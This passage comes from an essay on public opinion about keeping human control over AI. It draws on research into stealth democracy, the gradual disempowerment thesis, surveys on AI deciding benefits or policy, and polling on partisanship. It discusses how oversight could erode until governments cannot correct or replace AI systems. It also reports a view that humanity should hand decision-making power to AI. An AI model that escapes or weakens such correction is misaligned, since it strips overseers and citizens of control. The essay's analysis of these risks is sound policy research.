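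Werner and Marien (2022), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, are more favourable to procedure. Drawing on twelve experiments about how fair winners and losers think a decision is, they argue that researchers should compare participation with ordinary decisions by representatives, not with an ideal in which citizens accept every fair defeat. Losers may always be less satisfied than winners, but participation helps if it leaves them less dissatisfied than a decision by politicians alone would. By that standard the Swedish referendums achieved something, since even in the begging experiment people rated a referendum 0.7 points fairer than a council vote. They were not measurably more willing to accept the decision, however. Fairer procedures may still build trust over many decisions, which an experiment about a single one cannot detect.

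Politicians may also gain more from how they treat people than from who formally decides. Esaiasson and co-authors found that listening to citizens and explaining a decision increased acceptance of it more than following majority opinion did. But people who disliked the decision found it hard to believe that anyone had listened.

### How this differs from partisan trading

In Graham and Svolik's model, voters have a reason to tolerate an undemocratic act only if they see a difference between the candidates' parties or policies. Citizens who want stealth democracy have a reason even without such a difference, because they gain free time and less quarrelling whoever the other candidate is. Polarization strengthens the partisan's motive, whereas those who want stealth democracy do so partly because they believe everybody wants the same things.

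Bram (2025), in *Elitism versus Populism*, shows how much the partisan motive depends on an opponent. In five experiments, local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance. The tendency was strongest among committed ideologues, among people who saw their opponents as especially threatening, and among politicians in highly competitive districts. These results partly support the stealth citizen's suspicion of politicians, but they also suggest that replacing politicians with ordinary people would not help much.

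A committed partisan wants their own party to draw the electoral map, while someone who dislikes politics would leave it to a commission with nothing to gain. Many of the Californians who favoured independent commissions but voted to suspend their own seem to have felt both wishes, and to have set aside the wish for a neutral decision-maker once there was an opposing party to beat.

Stealth citizens should also object to different abuses than partisans do. A leader who bypasses parliament to get things done might appeal to stealth citizens of any party, and Littvay and colleagues found Americans unusually tolerant of governing by executive order. A leader who enriches friends should quickly lose their support, even if loyal partisans would forgive it. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. A candidate-choice experiment could measure stealth attitudes beforehand and then compare how much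 respondents punish a corrupt candidate and one who merely ignores the legislature.

Making the parties' platforms more alike would give partisans less reason to tolerate undemocratic acts but would not help people who find politics tiresome. For such people, Theiss-Morse recommends teaching students that ordinary people disagree for good reasons, and having the students practise reaching agreement in simulations. The two accounts differ most on cleaner government, which would bring people back into politics if Neblo and colleagues are right. If Hibbing and Theiss-Morse are right, people would instead feel free to stop paying attention, so more honest officials would make what the pair call "government by autopilot" more likely.

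## Whether people would give up control over AI for better results

Voters who tolerate undemocratic acts usually get something in return, and people who tolerated weaker control over AI would get something too. A partisan might like a system that often decides their way, and someone who wants neutral officials and less politics might like one that simply works. From the evidence about voters, one can build a pessimistic argument in four steps:

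1. AI-run institutions will give people things they want, such as quicker decisions or more decisions in their favour.
2. Keeping human control will cost some of these gains, because people who check AI systems take time and sometimes overrule correct decisions.
3. Voters have accepted weaker courts and biased electoral rules in return for smaller gains.
4. People will therefore let human control over AI weaken as well.

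The word "smaller" in the third step is a guess, because nobody has measured both kinds of gain on the same scale. But the loss in the second step will probably grow as AI improves. Suppose officials wrongly refuse a benefit to 10 of every 100 people entitled to it. If an AI system would wrongly refuse 9, letting officials decide means that one more person in every hundred is wrongly refused. If a later version would wrongly refuse only 2, letting officials decide means that eight more are.

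A voter willing to accept up to five extra refusals to keep humans in control would keep the officials in the first case and drop them in the second, even though they value control equally in both. Polarization affects voters in much the same way, because they must give up more to act on a principle they still hold.

### What gradual disempowerment assumes about voters

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments serve people partly because people vote, but also because governments cannot function without them. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and police officers who could refuse an order. If AI did most of this work and produced most of the tax revenue, governments would have less reason to keep citizens content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by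 oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens.

Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Oversight boards might struggle to control the AI systems that carry out policy.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition is the main reason people would give up control over AI. In their account, a company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a country that insists on it falls behind its rivals. They do not claim that voters will agree to give up control for better results, and they present no data on voters. Surveys of whether people want to keep control therefore can neither confirm nor refute their hypothesis.

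Voters matter most to the hypothesis through their support for protective laws. Kulveit and colleagues discuss laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue. They warn that such measures often sacrifice potential benefits, and that the incentive to get around them grows with the benefits lost. In a democracy, these laws would last only if voters kept accepting that loss, and the evidence about voters bears on whether they would.

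*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) critiques Kulveit and colleagues' account, among others, and points out that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is open to doubt, because people losing jobs and influence might use their remaining power to interrupt that progress.

### Speed, accuracy and a human decision

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) is the newest experiment to measure how much accuracy people would give up for human involvement, though it concerns hiring by companies rather than public decisions. In this conjoint experiment, the AI decided alone, screened applicants for a human who then decided, or advised a human. Having a human decide made job seekers about 29 percentage points more likely to choose a process. Cutting the share of qualified applicants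 wrongly rejected from 30 to 10 percent had almost the same effect. Job seekers would thus accept roughly 20 more wrongful rejections per hundred qualified applicants to have a human decide.

People seem to value a human decision much less when it concerns welfare benefits. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked a representative sample of 987 Americans to rate, from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI), whether they preferred public servants who took eight weeks to decide a claim or an AI program that was faster but wrongly refused more people. Each week saved made up for 2.4 percentage points of lost accuracy. In Britain, where the hypothetical wait was four weeks, each week saved made up for 5 points.

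A third experiment, in which 800 Americans chose between AI programs, found nearly the same trade-off rate as the first. Each one percent cut in waiting time made up for a loss of 0.2 points of accuracy. The baseline wait was 40 working days, so cutting it by a week, or 12.5 percent, made up for a loss of about 2.5 points.

These figures describe a trade between speed and accuracy. Answers about an AI that is exactly as fast and accurate as public servants show how much people value having a human decide. In that case, British respondents averaged 45.4, only slightly on the human side of the midpoint.

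People may care more about a human decision when their own livelihood depends on it. The job seekers were judging a process they might face, while many of Dong and colleagues' respondents had never claimed benefits. In both countries, claimants were about six points less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide. Non-claimants also overestimated claimants' willingness, by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain, where the researchers paid people for accurate guesses. A majority that misjudges what claimants want could therefore approve a faster system whose mistakes fall on that minority.

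An experiment in December 2019 also found that people cared more about results than about human involvement. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, had 2,143 people in Britain choose between systems for issuing visas and parking permits. The algorithm made between 25 and 100 percent of the decision and was correct 80, 90 or 99 percent of the time. Respondents usually preferred more human involvement, but accuracy and cost mattered more to them. When the rules for parking permits gave officials a lot of discretion, respondents wanted humans to make no more than 25 percent of the decision, perhaps because they feared favouritism. In the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, Horvath concludes that people are "willing to forgo heavy human supervision" if they get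 technology that works.

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a survey, one from before the boom and one from after. In the second wave, far fewer people wanted AI to make decisions with humans stepping in only when necessary. Hiring was the one exception, where support for this arrangement rose slightly, from 18 to 20 percent.

A right to appeal made a system more popular in Horvath and colleagues' study, but telling Dong and colleagues' British respondents about one made no significant difference. This may be because Horvath and colleagues' respondents could compare a system that allowed appeals with one that did not, whereas each of Dong and colleagues' respondents saw only one arrangement and may have given it little thought.

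All these experiments measure whether people want a human to handle individual cases, which is only part of human control over AI. Having an official handle a case gives the public no control if the official approves whatever the computer recommends, while the public could still control a fully automatic system if parliament understood its rules and could change them.

### When people learn what they would lose

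A British experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) came closer to testing public control. Its 1,198 participants read about decisions on taxes, welfare and bail. In one version, officials did the work, as they do now. In another, AI handled routine tasks and brought clear benefits. Three others described the same benefits, but each added one drawback: the government could no longer manage without the AI, people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them.

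Reading only about the benefits of AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 points. Part of this increase is unsurprising, since one of the two trust questions asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and respondents had just read that AI would help it do so. The same text increased people's sense of losing control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

When the text also mentioned one of three drawbacks, trust fell below its level in the version with officials. The feeling of losing control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4, and 66 to 71 percent of respondents wanted the state to use less AI. The effects were very similar for all three drawbacks.

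This counts against the fourth step of the argument, because respondents knew about the benefits and still objected. But they didn't have to give anything up to object, since nobody told them that less AI would mean waiting longer for a tax refund. They also read a plain statement of the drawback, which a government introducing such a system would be unlikely to give them.

Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which the benefits appear first and people notice the drawbacks only after AI use has spread. By then a government may have lost the staff and knowledge it would need to work without AI. Yeung's respondents could still vote out their governor after a gradual series of violations, but people who object to AI only after it has spread might have no such option.

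Policy preferences in other countries also suggest that people would accept some sacrifice to keep control over AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment from December 2025 in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States. Respondents strongly supported regulating AI, generally put safety before innovation, and tended to prefer public governance to letting companies regulate themselves. But innovation is abstract, and people might answer differently if they had to accept slower hospital care.

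Personal experience of AI does not necessarily make people more accepting of it in government. Margalit and Raviv assigned more than 1,500 American workers to either a human manager or an algorithmic "AI boss". According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*, neither good nor bad experiences changed the workers' views on using AI in policing, welfare or education weeks later. Factual information did change their views. If this holds more widely, people will not come to accept AI-run government just because AI has been useful at work.

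### Who gains from the decision

People's behaviour may be more favourable to AI than their opinions. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments, with 5,639 participants, in which people faced a moral decision with real consequences. Participants handed the decision over more often when they could give it to an AI than to another person. However, they were giving up their own decision, which is different from letting someone else put an AI in charge of them.

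In an older study, *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) asked whether people wanted a human or an algorithm to redistribute their own and other people's earnings, and whether they might prefer the algorithm for its impartiality. Most chose the algorithm, contrary to earlier research.

Partisans may also want AI to take a decision away from the other side. For *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) asked about 2,500 Americans in the summer of 2024 whether AI should set the central bank's main interest rate. Donald Trump had appointed Jerome Powell, the bank's chair at the time, and Joe Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully present him as either party's choice. Support for handing the decision to AI was higher when respondents learned that a president of the other party had appointed Powell. Among people whose view of Powell changed because of this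 information, support rose by more than 45 percent.

That experiment varied whom the AI would replace but not whether its decisions would benefit the respondent. A more direct test would also tell some people that the AI was likely to raise rates and others that it was likely to cut them, then compare savers with borrowers. The Swedish experiments on referendums and councils suggest that the policy result would matter a great deal to respondents.

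AI might also help people accept decisions they dislike. All 181 participants in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) saw decisions that went against their preference. An AI-supported display of other people's experiences made those decisions seem more legitimate. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that AI can make a process easier to accept while leaving the decision to people.

### Surveys about replacing politicians

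The share of people who would let AI govern depends heavily on the question asked. One of the highest figures comes from an autumn 2025 poll of 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39, reported in Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*. Forty-one percent supported a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI "control the majority of public policy decisions", while 49 percent opposed it.

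The Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank, sponsored the poll and presented the results as a warning. In the same poll, 36 percent would let AI determine people's rights, and 35 percent would let it control the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war. The similar support for three such different proposals is suspicious. Some respondents may have been agreeing with whatever they read, as people did in the surveys on stealth democracy, or expressing anger at politicians.

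The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that studies public views of AI, offered more choices in its survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries. Of those surveyed, 36.6 percent thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. Far fewer wanted AI to make those decisions, as the table shows.

| What the AI would do | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Help people understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% |
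| Apply existing rules quickly, in place of a longer meeting | 33.0% |
| Represent a person's arguments | 26.6% |
| Find common ground that becomes the basis for new rules | 13.5% |
| Attend a meeting in a person's place | 9.5% |
| Decide on people's behalf | 3.7% |

The questions had different formats, so small differences in their results mean little, but support was clearly higher for AI giving advice than for AI making decisions. Even assuming AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8 percent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

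However, only 8.4 percent wanted another human to decide for them. Many of the rest presumably live under elected governments and don't attend meetings or read proposals, so their answers may describe how they would like to behave more than how they do. CIP's sample was also young, urban and used to the internet.

Americans are using AI more, but few want it to make final decisions. In a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 72 percent had used a major AI tool, up from 50 percent in late 2024. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on matters such as parole, a loan, a job application or who gets medical treatment first. In a spring 2026 poll, 32 percent of Americans trusted AI at least a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, and 23 percent trusted it that much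 to make ethical ones (YouGov 2026). *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* similarly found that people in Britain and Japan accept members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resist handing it democratic decisions.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that AI candidates and representatives in New Zealand, Russia, Denmark, Romania and Japan attracted more media attention than votes. The "AI mayor" in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo with 150,000 people, lost support over successive elections and won only 516 votes in 2022. These were novelty candidates using much weaker technology, so their results are little evidence of how a capable system would do now. Sharing decisions between AI and politicians may be more popular. In a 2024 study that the same work cites, more than 60 percent of respondents would have approved of giving AI a quarter of the weight in decisions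 and politicians the rest.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a virtual assistant called Diella the title of minister. Its task was to keep corruption out of government purchasing. More than a year later, Diella was not deciding who won public contracts, although the appointment had suggested that the government had put AI in charge of spending.

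In October 2026, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, still hoped to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government news release. In November, Rama said that work on building the new electronic system was ready to start. Diella is to collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registers, so that businesses no longer have to, and to help with technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids. People will still make the decisions, according to the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*.

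Yet the headline of 24 ore's *Rama*, a report from the same month, gives his aim as running procurement entirely through AI. Both statements could be true while people had little control. If Diella helped write the specifications and scored the bids, the official who signed the contract would formally decide, but might have no practical basis for choosing another company.

Critics doubt that the project is meant to fight corruption. In *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, Sula (2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for the embezzlement of public money. *OCCRP*, a report by the Albanian news site 24 ore, cites the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, as saying the agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders.

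These reactions come from journalists and do not show what most Albanians think. Rama made the appointment after winning the 2025 parliamentary election, so nobody had voted for or against it. Albanians also have not yet received the cleaner procurement that would make giving up control tempting. The case does illustrate that an AI system can look neutral while the people who build and instruct it have their own interests. Citizens who want a decision-maker with nothing to gain would have to check those people too.

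### Opponents, culprits and familiar rules

Voters who forgive a politician in their own party for acting undemocratically often do so to keep the other party out of power. People who insist on human control over parking permits have no opposing party to keep out, and they risk only slower service. This difference weakens the argument that people would give up control over AI for better results, at least for routine services.

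It may not last, because *Ad Machina* suggests that partisans find AI more attractive when it displaces an opponent, and the parties could also come to disagree about oversight. Rivalry with another country could have the same effect as rivalry between parties. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to hand military and economic decisions to AI because other governments are doing so. In the American experiment on threats from China and Russia, the prospect of conflict made respondents more tolerant of a leader who bypassed Congress. It might also make them more tolerant of an AI system that generals could not fully supervise.

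The lack of an obvious culprit strengthens the argument. Yeung's respondents knew which governor had broken the rules and could vote to recall him. Control over AI may weaken through hundreds of decisions by agencies and suppliers that voters don't elect. Voters can punish a prime minister who gives an AI a cabinet seat, but they will seldom hear about an office that stops checking its software's recommendations.

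People also have a much better idea of what a fair election looks like than of what proper oversight of AI involves. In the Rutgers survey, 82 percent of daily AI users said they understood the basics of how AI works, but on average they judged only 49 percent of 12 statements about it correctly. This makes it more likely that oversight will erode without people noticing. Wuttke and colleagues' results suggest that telling people about AI's drawbacks could partly remedy this, since a single paragraph about one drawback turned most respondents against more AI.

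Chu and colleagues' experiment on invented countries gives a further reason for concern. Participants would give up limits on a leader in return for wealth, but would not give up elections. Human oversight of AI resembles those limits more than it resembles voting. A government that kept elections but could no longer understand its own AI systems would take away the kind of safeguard people seem to value least.

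### Shared benefits and reversible decisions

Gerrymandering helps one party at the other's expense, but a shorter wait for a pension need not harm anyone. If the benefits of AI were real and widely shared, people would be more willing to give up control, and fewer would lose out and organise against it. A voter who prefers an AI system because it wrongly refuses fewer people may also be making a good decision, so evidence that voters excuse gerrymandering is a poor guide to whether they would choose badly here. However, the claimants in Dong and colleagues' study show that the benefits will not always be shared, and people who never use a service may underestimate its failures.

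People can also accept AI decisions without giving up control over them. Voters already let central banks set interest rates, and parliaments can change a bank's instructions or replace its leaders. If a government can switch an AI system off, correct it or return the work to officials, handing it a task may be reasonable. The argument has a serious gap between its third and fourth steps, because the experiments on speed and accuracy mostly concern delegation that a government could reverse.

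But a government can lose the ability to reverse a decision without choosing to. Suppose an agency automates its work and then cuts a tenth of its remaining trained staff each year because they have little to do. After ten years, about 35 percent are left. No single cut makes the AI irreplaceable, and each one saves money. The agency could check how dependent it had become by occasionally doing the work without AI, though the public would get slower service during those periods.

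The most important difference is that people who give up control over AI might be unable to regain it if they change their minds. Hungarians voted Orbán out after sixteen years, under electoral rules that his own party had written, and the new government could start changing the laws at once. A government elected to restore human control over AI might inherit systems that its officials could not understand or replace. Many episodes of democratic backsliding have ended in late corrections, but that would offer little reassurance if winning an election were not enough to restore control.

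No country has yet reached that point, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument that the loss of control could be permanent assumes AI replaces people well beyond government offices. As long as a state needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, those people could refuse to cooperate, even if elections had lost much of their force. The danger is greatest if the state comes to depend less on people while services keep improving, because voters would have to object before they had much to complain about.

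## Whether human oversight of AI could become a party issue

Most Californians who voted for a partisan district map did so to counter the other party's maps. Few Americans have a comparable reason to give up human oversight of AI, because neither party has made oversight a party cause. If one party backed oversight and the other backed faster AI development, some voters would have to choose between keeping control over AI and keeping their party in office.

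### How climate change became partisan

Issues often become partisan from the top down. Party leaders take opposing positions, and voters then learn their own party's position and move toward it. Most people have no settled view on technical subjects, so they can adopt their party's position without giving up one of their own.

American opinion on climate change sorted in this way over about two decades. In 1988, the Republican presidential candidate George H. W. Bush promised to act against the greenhouse effect. In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, just under half of each party's supporters said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats said so but only about four in ten Republicans, and by 2021 the figures were about eight in ten and three in ten. The gap had grown to about 50 points, and Democrats had moved further than Republicans.

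Leaders probably started the split. In late 1997 the Clinton administration campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions, and prominent Republicans attacked it. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the campaign. Overall opinion had barely changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans had moved apart.

Party leaders do not fully explain the divide over climate change, though. John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate in 2008, wanted a legal limit on emissions, yet by then Republican voters already differed sharply from Democrats on the issue. The proposed remedies probably mattered too, since people who dislike taxes and regulation have a reason to doubt a problem whose solution seems to require them.

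In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) asked why early American laws on AI avoided such a split. They surveyed 129 state legislative offices around the start of 2022 and studied laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Legislators of both parties supported regulation, partly because the issue was not yet associated with either party. In Idaho, for example, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial presented the bill as being about AI rather than criminal justice reform. The software also threatened the bail industry, which gave some businesses a reason to support regulating it.

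That agreement may not last. Jacobson and colleagues warn that both parties can accept light requirements, such as disclosure, and still divide over stronger ones later. They expect partisanship to grow as lobbying becomes better organised and AI becomes tied to issues that already divide the parties. They studied only bills that passed, so they may have missed earlier partisan fights that kept other bills from becoming law.

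### Concern, regulation and trust

Supporters of both parties still want human control over AI. In a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, about eight in ten American adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The shares were similar in both parties (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

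More specific questions divide the parties somewhat more. The table combines that poll with Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), and *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters.

| Opinion, with month in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap, in points |
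|---|---|---|---|
| Safety matters more than innovation (September) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| The US needs more regulation of AI (October) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (February) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| AI is developing too fast (September) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Approve of Trump's AI policy (September) | 4% | 40% | 36 |

All but the last of these gaps are small by American standards. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which the parties differed by 65 to 76 points on most issues but hardly at all on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. The gap over speed is uncertain. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question around the end of May, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. Differences in the questions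 and samples could explain why that gap was much smaller, so the two polls do not prove that the parties moved apart over the summer.

Majorities in both parties also back at least one specific remedy. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans supported a government review of the most advanced models before their wide release, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. That question mentioned no drawback, but a Politico poll did. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent of respondents to the Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split on whether to slow down if it meant falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead over China.

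Trust in the government has changed far more than support for regulation. In 2024, under Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under Trump, distrust had fallen by 9 points among Republicans and risen by 20 among Democrats, making Democrats the more sceptical party. In March 2025, 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively but only 36 percent trusted their own country, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025), so they had not turned against regulators in general.

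Partisans may trust a government more when their side runs it. But Trump's policies also differed from Biden's, so Democrats who wanted strict rules had a separate reason to lose confidence in the government.

Anderson and Bishop found that 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. Democratic concern had risen from 46 percent in 2023 while Republican concern had fallen from 59 percent, so the parties may have matched only briefly while their positions were changing.

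Jones (2024), in *Support for AI Development*, provides similar evidence from a survey that asked 11 Americans a day whether they supported further development of AI. Jones has since extended the results to May 2026. From December 2024, just after Trump's election, Republicans' average support was higher than Democrats'. The survey used an online panel that does not fully represent the country, and the timing is approximate because only about 330 people responded each month.

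Many Republicans also do not seem to know Trump's position, or have not adopted it. In the *Trump and AI* survey, 77 percent of Republicans approved of his overall performance, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy and 42 percent were unsure. When asked what Trump prioritised, 42 percent said innovation and 28 percent said safety.

Neither party has gained a clear advantage on the issue, either. In September 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic lead. In an AP-NORC poll, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans, and 39 percent trusted neither.

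### Experiments with party labels

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) tested how people react when a party misuses AI, which polls about AI in general cannot show. The June 2024 experiment included 4,451 Americans, split about evenly among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some read about Democrats using AI to deceive voters, others read about Republicans doing so, and a control group read nothing. Deceptive uses of AI in campaigns include fake recordings of politicians and automated accounts that pose as ordinary citizens.

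The researchers expected a partisan double standard, but neither supporters nor opponents rated the party significantly lower. Opponents may already have rated it so low that their ratings could barely fall, or people may expect every campaign to deceive them.

Across their three studies, Jungherr and colleagues found that people saw deceptive uses of AI as violations of political norms, and that learning about them increased support for strict regulation, even for a ban on AI development. People apparently blamed the technology more than the party. If they reacted the same way to failures of oversight, a government that lost control of an AI system might face calls for new laws but lose few votes, and so have little reason to be careful beforehand. This goes well beyond the evidence, because a fake recording is much less serious than an AI system that officials cannot correct, and because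 the experiment measured opinions of parties, not votes.

Party labels can affect views of AI when they identify who would lose power to it. Americans, for example, became more willing to let AI set interest rates after learning that the other party had appointed the central bank's chair. A direct test of whether voters would divide by party over AI oversight would present the same oversight law to some people as a Republican proposal and to others as a Democratic one. If the label barely changed support, voters would be harder to divide than the history of climate politics suggests.

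The source of a party's position may also matter. Robison, in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, found in three survey experiments that people followed their party's endorsement of a policy much less when they also learned that lobbyists or campaign donors had influenced it. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reports that distrust of large technology companies crosses party lines, so this may be a particular problem for parties when the policy concerns AI.

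### What pulls the parties apart

Trump has given Republicans a position to follow. On his first day back in office he revoked Biden's main order on AI safety, and his 2025 action plan favoured fewer rules. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that he has since opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider competition with other countries highly important.

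In July 2025 Trump also signed an order against "woke AI" that required federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. It treated ideas about diversity, equity and inclusion as a source of bias. This connected AI to an existing dispute about race, gender and free speech, and Jacobson and colleagues expect such connections to divide the parties. "Control over AI" could then mean different things to each party. A Republican might hear a call for oversight as a plan to censor chatbots, while a Democrat might see the order as political interference.

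Jobs could divide voters too. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. People who expected AI to replace workers wanted policies to delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred retraining. These beliefs tended to follow party lines, and the researchers think politicians could easily exploit them. But in the AP-NORC poll, most people in both parties said protecting workers was a high priority, so politicians might find it easier to divide voters over how to protect jobs than over whether to protect them.

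### What keeps them mixed

The strongest resistance to Trump's approach has come from his own party. His 2025 tax and spending bill originally included a ten-year halt to state laws on AI. States that passed such laws would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding, according to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the halt, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

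The vote makes Republicans look more united against overriding state laws than they were. Their leaders in Congress soon tried again. When that failed too, Trump ordered officials to draft a national framework that would be "minimally burdensome" for AI companies, as Toscano and Stone (2026) recount in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*.

Many Republican voters dislike that approach. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, found that Trump voters in Republican states preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them liable for harm. Voters also agreed more with statements on AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the technology investor Marc Andreessen. The statements differed in content as well as speaker, so the comparison does not show whom voters would follow. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward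 AI* (2026), Republicans were still the most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but the share who did had fallen from 41 to 35 percent in a year.

Trump has also moved slightly toward AI oversight. In June 2026 he signed an order that modestly increased it for the most advanced models, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*, though he kept his generally deregulatory policy.

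Democrats disagree among themselves too. In 2024 California's Democratic-controlled legislature passed a bill on the safety of advanced AI. Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House, opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom signed a narrower law the following year.

Campaign money has pushed both toward and away from a party split over AI oversight. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen's investment firm, started in 2025 with more than $100 million and supports candidates of both parties who favour light regulation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates of both parties who want stronger safeguards. This spending makes it harder for either party to present the other as the industry's party. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump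 group, and left-wing organisers responded by urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

In November 2026, the public argument about superintelligent AI was more between companies than between parties. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to such systems, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI then spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Nobody prominent in the argument openly defended giving up human control, so voters had no opposing positions to choose between. Such positions could still emerge over what control requires, such as whether people must approve each important decision or only be able to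 reverse it.

### What partisan coding would change

Partisan voters might excuse their own government for losing control over AI, as they excuse other failures by their own side. But broad agreement can protect oversight even less than partisan division does.

Suppose a government can no longer correct the AI system that decides benefit claims, and the opposition had supported the same system. In Graham and Svolik's model, voters who blame both parties equally subtract the same penalty from each, so no vote changes, however strongly people object. If only the governing party is to blame, it loses votes even when its own supporters discount the failure. In the earlier example with widely separated platforms, the government would lose about 6.3 points, or about 3.2 if its supporters counted the failure half as much.

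American opinion in late 2026 was close to the case in which the penalties cancel. Most voters wanted new regulation of AI and thought that neither Trump's administration nor Congress took its risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). But politicians risked little by ignoring this consensus, because two fifths of adults trusted neither party on the issue and Navigator Research found that people still considered it less urgent than inflation and the economy.

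Partisan conflict would give the opposition a reason to look for and publicise failures of oversight. An office that stops checking its software's recommendations is unlikely to attract attention unless somebody gains by exposing it. The government's supporters would distrust the opposition's accusation, but independents and journalists would at least hear it.

The calculation assumes that the penalty stays the same size once the parties take sides, but climate change suggests that it might not. As the parties divided over the issue, many Republicans stopped seeing a problem that their leaders needed to solve. If Republicans came to see AI oversight as a Democratic cause, some would no longer count its loss as a failure, and a Republican government could lose fewer votes than the example implies.

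Climate change also shows what each arrangement can achieve. In the late 1990s, when the two parties' voters held similar views, Congress passed no major law to limit emissions. In 2022 Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history with no Republican votes, but Republicans repealed much of it in 2025. Oversight of AI might not survive such reversals well. The automated agency in the earlier example would lose about a third of its trained staff in one presidential term, and the next government could not quickly replace their experience.

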